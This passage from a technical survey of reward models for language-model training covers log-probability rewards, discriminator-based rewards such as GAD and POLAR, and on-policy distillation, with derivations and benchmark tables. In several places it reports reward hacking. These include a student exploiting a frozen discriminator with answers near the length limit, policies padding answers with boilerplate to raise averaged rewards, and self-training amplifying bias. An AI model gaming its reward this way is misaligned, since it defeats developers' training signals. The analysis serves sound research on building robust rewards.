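
The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so ranking answers by the endogenous reward is the same as ranking them by log-probability. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) independently derived the same identity for models fine-tuned on example answers.

A two-token answer shows the cancellation. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the vocabulary has two tokens. The chosen token has a logit of 2 at the first position and 1 at the second, and the other token has a logit of 0 at both. The values of the two states are 2.13 and 1.31. The first token's reward is $2 - 1.31 = 0.69$ and the second's is 1, for a total of 1.69. The answer's log-probability plus the prompt's value is also $-0.44 + 2.13 = 1.69$.

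Adding 5 to both logits at the second position changes no probabilities and leaves the total at 1.69, but the first token's reward becomes $-4.31$ and the second's becomes 6. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) states more generally that logits match the Q-function only up to a term that depends on the state. The total reward for an answer is meaningful, but the way this formula divides it among the tokens is partly arbitrary.

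### Benchmark results and a training run

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs that checks whether a reward model notices subtle errors and ignores style. They took the probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They compared the endogenous reward with trained reward models and with other ways of using the same model as a judge. The best of these other ways was a verifier prompt, which asks whether an answer is good and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score.

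| Scorer | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Verifier prompt | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matches trained reward models without any further training, which is impressive, but the match depends on its results in chat. It trails the Skywork model in maths, code and safety. On the hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it does no better than chance, and the verifier prompt beats it by eight points. The model's probabilities also reflect its instruction tuning, so the result does not show that a raw pretrained model would do as well.

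Li, Xu and colleagues present verifiers as a special case of their method, since "Yes" is itself text and its log-probability can serve as the score. The algebra is right, but the verifier's score measures how likely the model is to approve an answer rather than how likely it is to write it. On the hard pairs, the verifier's score was more accurate.

Instructions change which answers are likely, so they can narrow the gap between likely answers and good ones. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the scoring model different system prompts and tested it on preferences from four fields. It picked the preferred academic answer 77% of the time with a prompt for academic work, but only 30% of the time with a prompt for entertainment.

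The scores in the experiments depart from the theoretical formula by giving later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, each token's weight was 7% lower than the previous token's, down to a floor of 3%. In the training run described below, weights fell by 5% per token with no floor, so the first 50 tokens of a long answer carried 92% of the total weight. Li, Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that early tokens influence later ones. The discounting probably also limits the effect of length, but it stops the intermediate values from cancelling. In the two-token example, giving the second token a weight of 0.95 makes the total 1.64 before the shift in logits and 1.39 after it, even though the two models assign identical probabilities to all text. The discounted score therefore depends partly on how the logits are shifted, which next-token training does not determine.

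The training run used Qwen2.5-Math-7B both as the policy and, frozen, as the source of the reward. The policy's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, to 10.7 on Minerva. In the one printed example, the untrained model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short solution.

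Some of that gain probably comes from sharpening, meaning that training made the model more consistent at solving problems it could already solve. Huang and colleagues provide evidence for this. They sampled 50 answers per question from several models and kept the one with the highest log-probability. For every task, this beat greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) with at least one model. Fine-tuning a small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on its own most probable answers raised its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 19% relative to greedy decoding. They point out that training a model on its own judgments cannot add information it does not already contain. Li, Xu and colleagues did not compare their run with sharpening methods that take less compute, such as greedy decoding or majority voting, so their results do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

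It also did not involve copying a different model. Li, Xu and colleagues propose using a strong teacher's endogenous reward to train a smaller student, but they did not test this. With a suitable randomness bonus, the proposed method becomes on-policy distillation.

### What the theorems establish

Li, Xu and colleagues also prove two theorems about the endogenous reward. Both assume that the training text comes from an expert whose behaviour is optimal for the true reward, apart from the randomness that soft optimality allows. This assumption makes likely text good by definition, and the theorems show only how errors in the model's probabilities carry over.

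Rafailov and colleagues raise the case of a misconception that half the population believes. If half of all texts on the subject repeat it, the assumption implies that repeating it is as good as stating the truth. The log-probability of a specific answer can be even more misleading. If the misconception always appears in the same words, with probability 50%, while the truth appears in ten wordings with probability 5% each, every true answer scores 2.3 points below the false one.

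The assumption is more reasonable for carefully chosen example answers than for web text. It is also harmless if the developer only wants the policy to resemble the reference model, since the developer has then chosen to treat the reference model as the expert. But in that case the theorems give no reason to think the reference model's answers are good.

One theorem compares the model's expected reward with the expert's, before and after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. Let $H$ be the length of the answer in tokens, let each token earn a true reward between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the model's largest error in log-probability for any token in any context. The original model's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most an amount of order $H^2\varepsilon$. After reinforcement learning, the shortfall is at most of order $H\varepsilon$. Li, Xu and colleagues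 attribute the difference to compounding errors, which occur when a model that imitates token by token makes a mistake that leads to contexts where it makes more.

For an answer of 100 tokens with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1$, the two limits are about 7.1 and 0.2 points out of a possible 100, using the constants in the proofs. This does not prove that training improves the model, because the theorem gives no lower bound on the original model's shortfall, which could be 0.1 even though its upper bound is 7.1.

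The larger limit can also be tightened. If no log-probability is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$ per token and $H\varepsilon^2/2$ over the whole answer. Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a limit on the difference in probabilities, then caps the original model's shortfall at $H^{1.5}\varepsilon/2$. In the example, this cap is 0.5 points, much closer to the trained policy's 0.2.

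Both limits are useful only if the model is very accurate. With $\alpha = 1$, the guarantee for the trained policy is $2H\varepsilon$, which exceeds the maximum possible reward once $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5. The guarantee becomes uninformative if the probability of even one token in one context is off by a factor of 1.65, and any real model will make many such errors.

The other theorem, on comparing two answers, has the same weakness. It bounds the error in the preference probability by $\alpha H \varepsilon/2$. For a 1,000-token answer with $\alpha = 1$, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.002, because the error in a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

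### Repeating the step, and amplifying bias

Li, Xu and colleagues show that a model does not improve from a second round of training on its own endogenous reward. After the first round, the policy is already optimal for the original reward. It is also optimal for the new reward extracted from it, so training on that reward returns the same policy.

Their proof assumes that the first round finds the best policy exactly, with no KL penalty. If there is a penalty and the new model becomes both anchor policy and reference model, a second round does change the policy, but only by sharpening it further. At $\beta = 0.5$, the answer that started at 60% rises to 77% after one round and 97% after two. With more rounds, the policy gets closer to always giving the answer that was most likely at the start.

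The same arithmetic applies to a bias or a false belief. If a model gives a stereotyped answer 60% of the time, training on its own probabilities can make it give that answer nearly always. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that bias can reinforce itself in this way, and that a model may reward itself for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful. They suggest using the endogenous reward for most of the training signal and adding occasional corrections from people or a rule-based checker. They have not tested how many corrections this would take.

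### Short answers and long answers

Every token with a probability below 1 lowers an answer's log-probability, so the score favours short answers. For example, an answer of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.5, scores $10 \log 0.5 = -6.9$, while an answer of 40 tokens, each with probability 0.8, scores $40 \log 0.8 = -8.9$. The short answer scores higher even though the reference model gave each of its tokens a much lower probability.

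Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order, with $-0.69$ for the short answer and $-0.22$ for the long one. But a policy can exploit the average too, by padding the short answer with boilerplate. Adding 30 tokens, each with probability 0.99, raises its average to $-0.18$, above the long answer's. Averaging is safer for choosing among finished answers than as a reward in training, where the policy has many chances to learn to pad.

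Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer school mathematics problems many times and picked the most probable answer to each. Accuracy sometimes fell as they drew more samples, because the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Selecting by average probability per token generally gave larger gains.

With the log-ratio, a token can raise or lower the score, depending on which of the two models gives it the higher probability, so a longer answer doesn't automatically score worse. Li, Vu and colleagues tested how much this matters in training. They fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers from Open-Orca, a dataset that includes answers written by other language models. They then trained each model further by reinforcement learning with one of two rewards, and had GPT-4o compare the results with those of the fine-tuned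 model on three sets of prompts.

The new policy won only 40–51% of comparisons when the reward was the fine-tuned model's log-probability, so training mostly made the policy worse. It won 55–67% when the reward was the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model to a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. The log-ratio rewards whatever the second half of fine-tuning made more likely, so it can push the policy past the fine-tuned model instead of back to it. The halfway checkpoint worked best, and Li, Vu and colleagues suggest this is because an earlier one makes the reward noisy and a later one leaves too little difference to measure.

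They gave the policy a separate reward for each token, which can show where an answer goes wrong. In an example about overtime pay, they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward while most of the other tokens' rewards barely changed. Across the four models, token-level rewards nearly always beat a single reward at the end of the answer. With Mistral 7B, the win rate on one set of prompts was 61% with token-level rewards and 47% without them. They also tried the discounting that Li, Xu and colleagues used, but win rates were highest without any discounting.

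The two papers' results therefore conflict on whether a plain log-probability reward helps. The difference in tasks may explain this. Mathematics problems have one right answer, on which probable solutions tend to agree, whereas an open-ended request has many good answers, and the most probable one is often short and bland. Discounting may also have reduced the length bias in the mathematics run. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

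### Why a scoring head generalises better

A developer with preference labels can use them to train a standard reward model, which has a linear layer as its scoring head, or to train a language model's probabilities so that the log-ratio predicts the labels, as in direct preference optimisation. Earlier researchers had noticed that log-ratio rewards do worse on new data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues investigated why by training both kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss.

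They worked out how one small training step on a labelled pair changes the score of an answer outside the training data. To keep the mathematics manageable, they held the model's internal vectors fixed. With a scoring head, the change is proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{w} - h_{l} \big\rangle,$$

where $h_{\text{new}}$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the vectors for the new answer, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The score rises if the new answer's vector is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's. These vectors largely encode meaning, so the lesson carries over to answers that express the same thing in other words.

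With a log-ratio reward, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. The probabilities at each position must sum to one, so raising the probability of "Yes" lowers that of "Absolutely", even when they mean the same thing. Training on a preferred answer can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase. In a simplified case with one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that a log-ratio reward never gets above 50% accuracy on answers whose tokens did not appear in training, while a scoring head can rank them correctly.

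In a small experiment, both kinds of reward model were trained to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, using four hand-written answers of each type. Both ranked those answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the scoring head was still perfect, but the log-ratio reward ranked nearly every pair backwards, getting only about 2% right.

The difference was smaller on realistic data. The table gives averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained either on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

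| Training data | Test answers | Scoring head | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out solutions | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths solutions from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

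The log-ratio reward does worse than the scoring head when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. It does about as well or better when the subject changes, and its ten-point lead on maths and code is still unexplained. The scoring head also produces more widely spread scores, which earlier work by some of the same researchers found makes reinforcement learning easier.

Razin and colleagues also rule out three other explanations. The first is that a log-ratio reward is harder to learn because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They prove that it need not, and confirm this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. The trained model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but could not produce a single correct one. The second explanation is that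 the log-ratio uses internal vectors from the middle of the answer, before its meaning is complete, and the third is that it subtracts the anchor policy's log-probability. They tested these by training scoring heads on the intermediate vectors and training probability-based rewards without the subtraction, and neither change accounted for the difference.

These results concern rewards trained on preference labels, so they do not apply directly to the endogenous reward, which uses no labels. But any score built from token probabilities depends on the exact wording, as the example of a misconception with one wording and a truth with ten illustrates. There is also some evidence from longer tasks, where *AgentRM* (2025) found that a trained model did better than an implicit reward or a prompted judge for scoring the work of language-model agents.

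A developer can check for the problem before training a policy, using only a few hundred answer pairs with known preferences and another language model to paraphrase them. If paraphrasing often changes which answer in a pair gets the higher reward, the policy will learn to imitate the reference model's phrasing along with whatever made its answers good.

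## Training a discriminator to recognise the reference model's text

A discriminator is a model trained to tell one source's text from another's. To build a reward from one, a developer collects answers from the reference model and from another source, often the policy itself, and trains the discriminator to score the reference model's answers higher. Each answer's label is its source, so no person or model has to judge quality.

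Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a discriminator to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the policy's and uses the discriminator's output as the policy's reward. Self-play fine-tuning (2024) brought a similar idea to language models, training the model to score the example answers in its training data above answers it wrote itself in the previous round.

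### Labelling pairs by author

The simplest version, used for half of the main preference data in *Olmo 3*, always treats a larger model's answer as better than a smaller model's. It needs no separate discriminator, because under direct preference optimisation the policy's log-ratio to the anchor policy serves as the discriminator.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on pairs of answers from two models can improve a policy even when neither model is much better than the policy. The policy was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it on pairs from the 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 raised its average to 63.4, although the larger Qwen model scores only 57.5. The usual preference dataset for this policy, which uses answers from much stronger models, raised the average to 63.0,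 and having GPT-4o judge those answers cost about $10,000.

The "delta" in "delta learning" is the difference in quality between the two answers. Geng and colleagues think this difference matters more than how good the better answer is. Labelling by size is crude, but GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and training on GPT-4o's own labels for the same pairs gave a score of 62.9.

*Olmo 3* has the clearest comparison with imitation. A development version of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.3 across benchmarks. Further fine-tuning on answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 lowered the average to 64.5. Training the model instead to prefer those answers to ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised it to 72.9. Most of the gain was in competition mathematics, code and logic puzzles, while instruction-following fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

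In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the count to 81, and almost every word was a heading. The policy had learned from the difference between the examples to write more headings, and it wrote far more than either example contained.

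### What the score measures

The overshoot follows from what an ideal discriminator computes. Let $\pi_{\text{copied}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model writes answer $y$ to a given prompt, and $q(y)$ the probability that the other source does. Each training pair has one answer from each. Two answers, $i$ and $j$, can be paired in two ways. Either the reference model wrote $i$ and the other source wrote $j$, which has probability $\pi_{\text{copied}}(i)\,q(j)$, or the reverse, which has probability $\pi_{\text{copied}}(j)\,q(i)$.

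As with soft labels, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the score gap equals the log-odds of the label:

$$r(i) - r(j) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{copied}}(i)\,q(j)}{\pi_{\text{copied}}(j)\,q(i)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{copied}}(i)}{q(i)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{copied}}(j)}{q(j)}.$$

One score satisfies this for every pair of answers at once:

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{copied}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

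where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove this for a discriminator that can represent any score, provided both sources give every answer some probability. The score measures how much more typical an answer is of the reference model than of the other source. Quality affects it only where the two sources differ in quality.

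In delta learning, both sources are fixed models. Putting this score into the closed-form solution gives a best policy proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the large model uses bullet points in 60% of its answers and the small one in 40%. The large model's odds of using them are then 2.25 times the small one's. At $\beta = 0.1$, training to the optimum would multiply the policy's odds of using bullet points by $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300. Training would amplify sound reasoning in the same way if the large model reasons soundly more often than the small one, which is how two weak models can improve a stronger one. This may also be why *Olmo 3* found it important to stop preference training early.

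If the discriminator is trained to distinguish the reference model's text from the policy's, the ideal reward is $\log(\pi_{\text{copied}}/\pi)$. Its average over the policy's answers is minus the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. So an ideal discriminator, retrained after every policy update, gives the same reward as on-policy distillation, but estimates it from text samples instead of computing it from the reference model's probabilities.

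Once the policy matches the reference model, the ratio is 1 and the reward is the same for every answer, good or bad. The reward pulls a better policy back toward the reference model. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the reference model 70%, the correct answer scores $\log(0.7/0.9) = -0.25$ and the wrong one scores $\log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$.

### When authorship labels teach style

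Any feature that differs between the two models helps to predict the label, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out by how much. If the larger model's answers have some feature with probability $p_c$ and the smaller model's with probability $p_r$, then guessing the author from that feature alone is right with probability

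$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

A feature that appears in 70% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's gives a discriminator 70% accuracy. More data from the same two models doesn't change this.

A simple classifier could usually tell a larger model's answers to school mathematics problems from a smaller model's using only 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, with length excluded. The area under its ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. Length was a further clue in some pairs. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the longer answer 82% of the time when paired with the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

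The results of training were also much worse than in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Training a small OLMo 2 model on answers from many models, judged by a language model, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on answers from a single pair of models, labelled by model size, lowered the score by 0.1 points on average across several pairs. Yet with single-pair data, the policies became about 27 percentage points better at telling the two answers apart, as one would expect if they were learning style.

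Geng and colleagues had found that data from a single pair of models matched judged data on a larger OLMo 2 model (55.0 against 54.8). The two papers used different policies, pairs and prompts, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Curci and colleagues' results are still a good reason to test a pair on a small scale before building a large dataset from it.

A few other results show that a gap in size isn't enough:

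- In Geng and colleagues' experiments, pairing the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with the 32-billion or 14-billion version made the policy worse than before training. They suspect that the policy was learning to avoid answers that were better than its own.
- *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with two search agents from one family, where training on the pairs lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points. Comparison with the known answers could settle only about a fifth of the pairs in its data, mostly because both answers were wrong in the rest. Where it could, the size label was right for 84–89% of agent tasks but only 66–67% of reasoning tasks.
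- Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained a reasoning model on pairs from a single smaller model and varied which answers were correct. Its mathematics score rose from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0 in every case, even when the label preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

Small differences in one experiment suggest that the direction of the labels matters, although the last result raises the possibility that some of the benefit of preference training has little to do with them. When Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to prefer its own answers to a 3-billion-parameter model's, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it with the labels reversed instead lowered the average to 63.2.

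Using more models weakens the link between style and label. Curci and colleagues tried this with nine models, ranking them by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. The average gain from training rose for three of the four policies they tested (for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, from 0.8 to 2.0 points), but remained well below the gain from judged data. Developers can also filter the pairs. *Olmo 3* limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens for the chat data in its non-reasoning model.

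### Updating the discriminator during training

With fixed pairs, nothing tells the policy when it has gone past the reference model. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) addresses this by retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, set it up as a game between the policy $\pi$, which is the student here, and a discriminator $D$:

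$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(x,y_{\text{student}})\big)\Big].$$

The discriminator is trained to lower this loss by scoring the teacher's answer above the student's, while the student is trained to raise it by writing answers that score well. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the discriminator could do no better than guess, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

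The discriminator is a copy of the student with a scoring head. Training has two stages:

1. In the warm-up, which lasts one pass through the data, the student is fine-tuned on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart.
2. For two more passes, the student writes eight answers to each prompt, the discriminator scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The discriminator then trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's answer.

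Both the student and the discriminator need a warm-up, because the student learns little from a discriminator that is too weak or that tells the two models' text apart too easily. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method scored 50.8, compared with 49.7 without the student's warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's. Making the discriminator larger than the student didn't help.

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and collected its answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. To evaluate the students, they had GPT-4o answer each test prompt and then grade its own answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's percentage of the total points, so 50 means a tie with GPT-4o. The teacher scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

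| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD | Tokens per answer, before / after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 / 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 / 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 / 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 / 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 / 395 |

GAD beat fine-tuning for every student. The advantage was larger on three sets of prompts from other sources, where fine-tuning lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's average from 49.5 to 49.1 and GAD raised it to 51.0. In almost all comparisons, human raters preferred the GAD student's answer more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

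The 14-billion-parameter student's lead over GPT-5-Chat is less convincing. Its answers were a third longer than the teacher's, and language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report partly by its GPT-4o score. The extra length is surprising, because an ideal discriminator would detect the difference from the teacher and lower the student's scores. The trained discriminator either didn't detect it or gave it little weight.

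### What happens when the discriminator is frozen

The paper's most informative experiment tests whether the discriminator needs updating during training. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers, trained a discriminator on that student's output for two passes, and then froze the discriminator and used it as an ordinary reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536 and nothing like the teacher's. When they kept updating the discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

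A frozen discriminator has to score answers unlike any it trained on. Even a perfect one would give the wrong rewards as the student changes, because it compares the teacher with the initial student. Suppose the teacher uses tables in 40% of its answers and the student initially uses them in 20%. The perfect discriminator scores an answer with a table 0.98 higher than one without. If it is frozen, that bonus stays at 0.98 even when the student uses tables in 40% or 80% of its answers. An updated discriminator would reduce the bonus to zero at 40% and turn it into a penalty of 1.79 at 80%.

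A developer who wants to copy a model this way should therefore retrain the discriminator throughout training. This requires the teacher's answer to every training prompt, but the developer can collect those answers in advance and doesn't need access to the teacher during training.

### Keeping some of the student's old answers

If the discriminator is retrained only on the student's latest answers, any mistake the student stops making for a while drops out of the training data, and the discriminator may no longer penalise the mistake when it returns. Ma and colleagues, at Meta, therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with recent answers from earlier versions of the student, each still paired with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. They call these older answers persistent negatives. The student trains only on its new answers.

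This makes the denominator of the discriminator's ratio a mixture of the current student and its recent versions. In an example from the paper, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and the current student gives it 20% of the time, so the ideal discriminator scores A 2.77 above B. If recent versions of the student gave A half the time, mixing them in reduces the gap to 2.01. A still ranks above B, but the reward reacts less to one unusual version of the student.

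The drawback of using stored answers from earlier students is that the reward is no longer exactly the same for every answer when the student matches the teacher. It is still higher for whatever earlier students did too rarely. The effect should be small, because the stored answers go back only about 16 steps.

Ma and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of prompts, using GPT-5-Chat's answers as the training data and three language models as judges. The scores below are averages over the four sets, on the same scale as before. They are comparable only within a row.

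| Student | Judge | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD | GAD with persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

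Persistent negatives helped in every case, by 1 to 2 points. The table also shows that GAD outperformed fine-tuning when a different group tested it, but for the Qwen student the advantage was only 0.1 to 0.5 points when scored by the two Qwen judges.

In one GAD run, the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average. A perfect copy of the teacher would have reduced this to 50%, so the student was far from matching the teacher, and the reward never went flat. The discriminator's accuracy also fell below 50% six times, meaning the student's answers briefly scored higher than the teacher's. This happened once with persistent negatives.

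### POLAR: one discriminator for many reference models

GAD trains a new discriminator for every student and teacher. POLAR, by Dou and colleagues, does most of the training in advance, by teaching one network to judge whether any two answers came from the same model. Its training data comes from a pool of 184 models, counting 78 checkpoints of a single model. For each prompt, one model from the pool writes two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another writes one, $b$. The score takes a pair of answers as input, and the loss is

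$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big).$$

Here $a_1$ serves as the reference answer, and the network learns to give a higher score to the answer by the same author. By the same derivation as before, the ideal score is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability if it shares an author with $a_1$ and its probability if it doesn't. Training requires no labels but takes a lot of computing power. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, using 912 GPUs for 175 hours.

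POLAR still relies on human preferences in the next stage, fine-tuning. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that company staff ranked by hand. The best answer serves as the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best above the worst.

Fine-tuning on human rankings also makes a large difference. Dou and colleagues tested whether the 1.8-billion-parameter version could tell which of two answers people had ranked higher, given the top-ranked answer as a reference. Before fine-tuning, when it had only been trained to recognise authorship, it was right 66.3% of the time. This was barely better than the 65.5% achieved by measuring each answer's similarity to the reference with a standard text-embedding model from OpenAI. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 74.0%.

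Dou and colleagues say that 150,000 examples is far fewer than other reward models need. They list 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B, but elsewhere they say it was trained on 80,000 preference pairs. WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, did use far more data, about 15 million pairs from public forums.

### How much each part of POLAR contributes

To train a policy, POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt. Dou and colleagues used 1.25 million prompts, with answers generated by GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models without human annotators. The policy therefore learned to copy a mixture of strong models, using scores from a reward model that people had helped to tune.

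Training against the 7-billion-parameter POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, compared with 49.6 for WorldPM, the best of the other reward models. Qwen2.5-32B's average rose from 64.5 to 70.5 with POLAR and to 67.2 with WorldPM. The comparison favours POLAR because it could use the strong models' answers. Dou and colleagues tried giving the other reward models those answers too, but this made them less effective, probably because they had not been trained to use such answers.

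The ablations separate the contributions better. They use InternLM3-8B as the policy, which averaged 56.5 before training.

| Training method | 1.8-billion-parameter reward model | 7-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only, no reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR, with pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

With the larger reward model, the total gain is 6.7 points. An ordinary reward model trained on the human rankings accounts for 3.2 points, reference answers add 1.0, and pre-training the reward model to recognise authorship adds 2.4. With the smaller reward model, authorship pre-training accounts for about half of the gain. Pre-training clearly helps, but the headline results also depend on human labels.

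Only Qwen2.5-32B improved when fine-tuned directly on the reference answers, gaining 1.3 points. InternLM3-8B's average stayed at 56.4, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 55.0 to 54.7. Qwen2.5-7B's average reached 60.9 when POLAR instead scored its answers against the same references.

Two examples in the paper show how closely the score still follows the reference answer. The first prompt asks how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". An exact copy of the reference answer scores 0.69, and the same answer in slightly different words scores −1.34. A correct answer that counts the letters one by one scores −6.48, closer to a plainly wrong answer (−9.52) than to the copy. The second prompt asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A good original joke scores −6.92, only slightly better than an answer that copies the reference but replaces the spice and sandworms with magic and dark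 wizards (−7.71).

The ranking is right in both examples, but the policy is rewarded far more for matching the reference answer than for being correct or original. This does little harm when a question has one good answer. For creative or open-ended requests, Dou and colleagues suggest using several reference answers per prompt, which would give the policy more than one way to score well.

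## Choosing between a reward model and direct distillation

A developer who wants one model to behave like another can build a reward model from the second model or distil it directly, without a reward model. The two options overlap in on-policy distillation, where the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token. This is reinforcement learning with the teacher as the reward model. The choice therefore depends on whether the student should learn from its own text or the teacher's, and whether the teacher's probabilities are a good enough reward.

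### On-policy distillation as reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL, which is the divergence from the student $\pi$ to the teacher $\pi_{\text{copied}}$, averaged over the student's own answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{copied}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{copied}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The average of the first term is minus the student's entropy, $H(\pi)$, which measures how varied its answers are. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

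$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{copied}}(y\mid x)\big] + H(\pi).$$

This is reinforcement learning with the teacher's log-probability as the reward, plus a bonus for variety. Without the bonus, the best policy would always write the teacher's most probable answer. If the bonus has a weight of exactly 1, the best policy matches the teacher's distribution.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, put the same objective into the form used in RLHF. Adding and subtracting the anchor policy's log-probability gives

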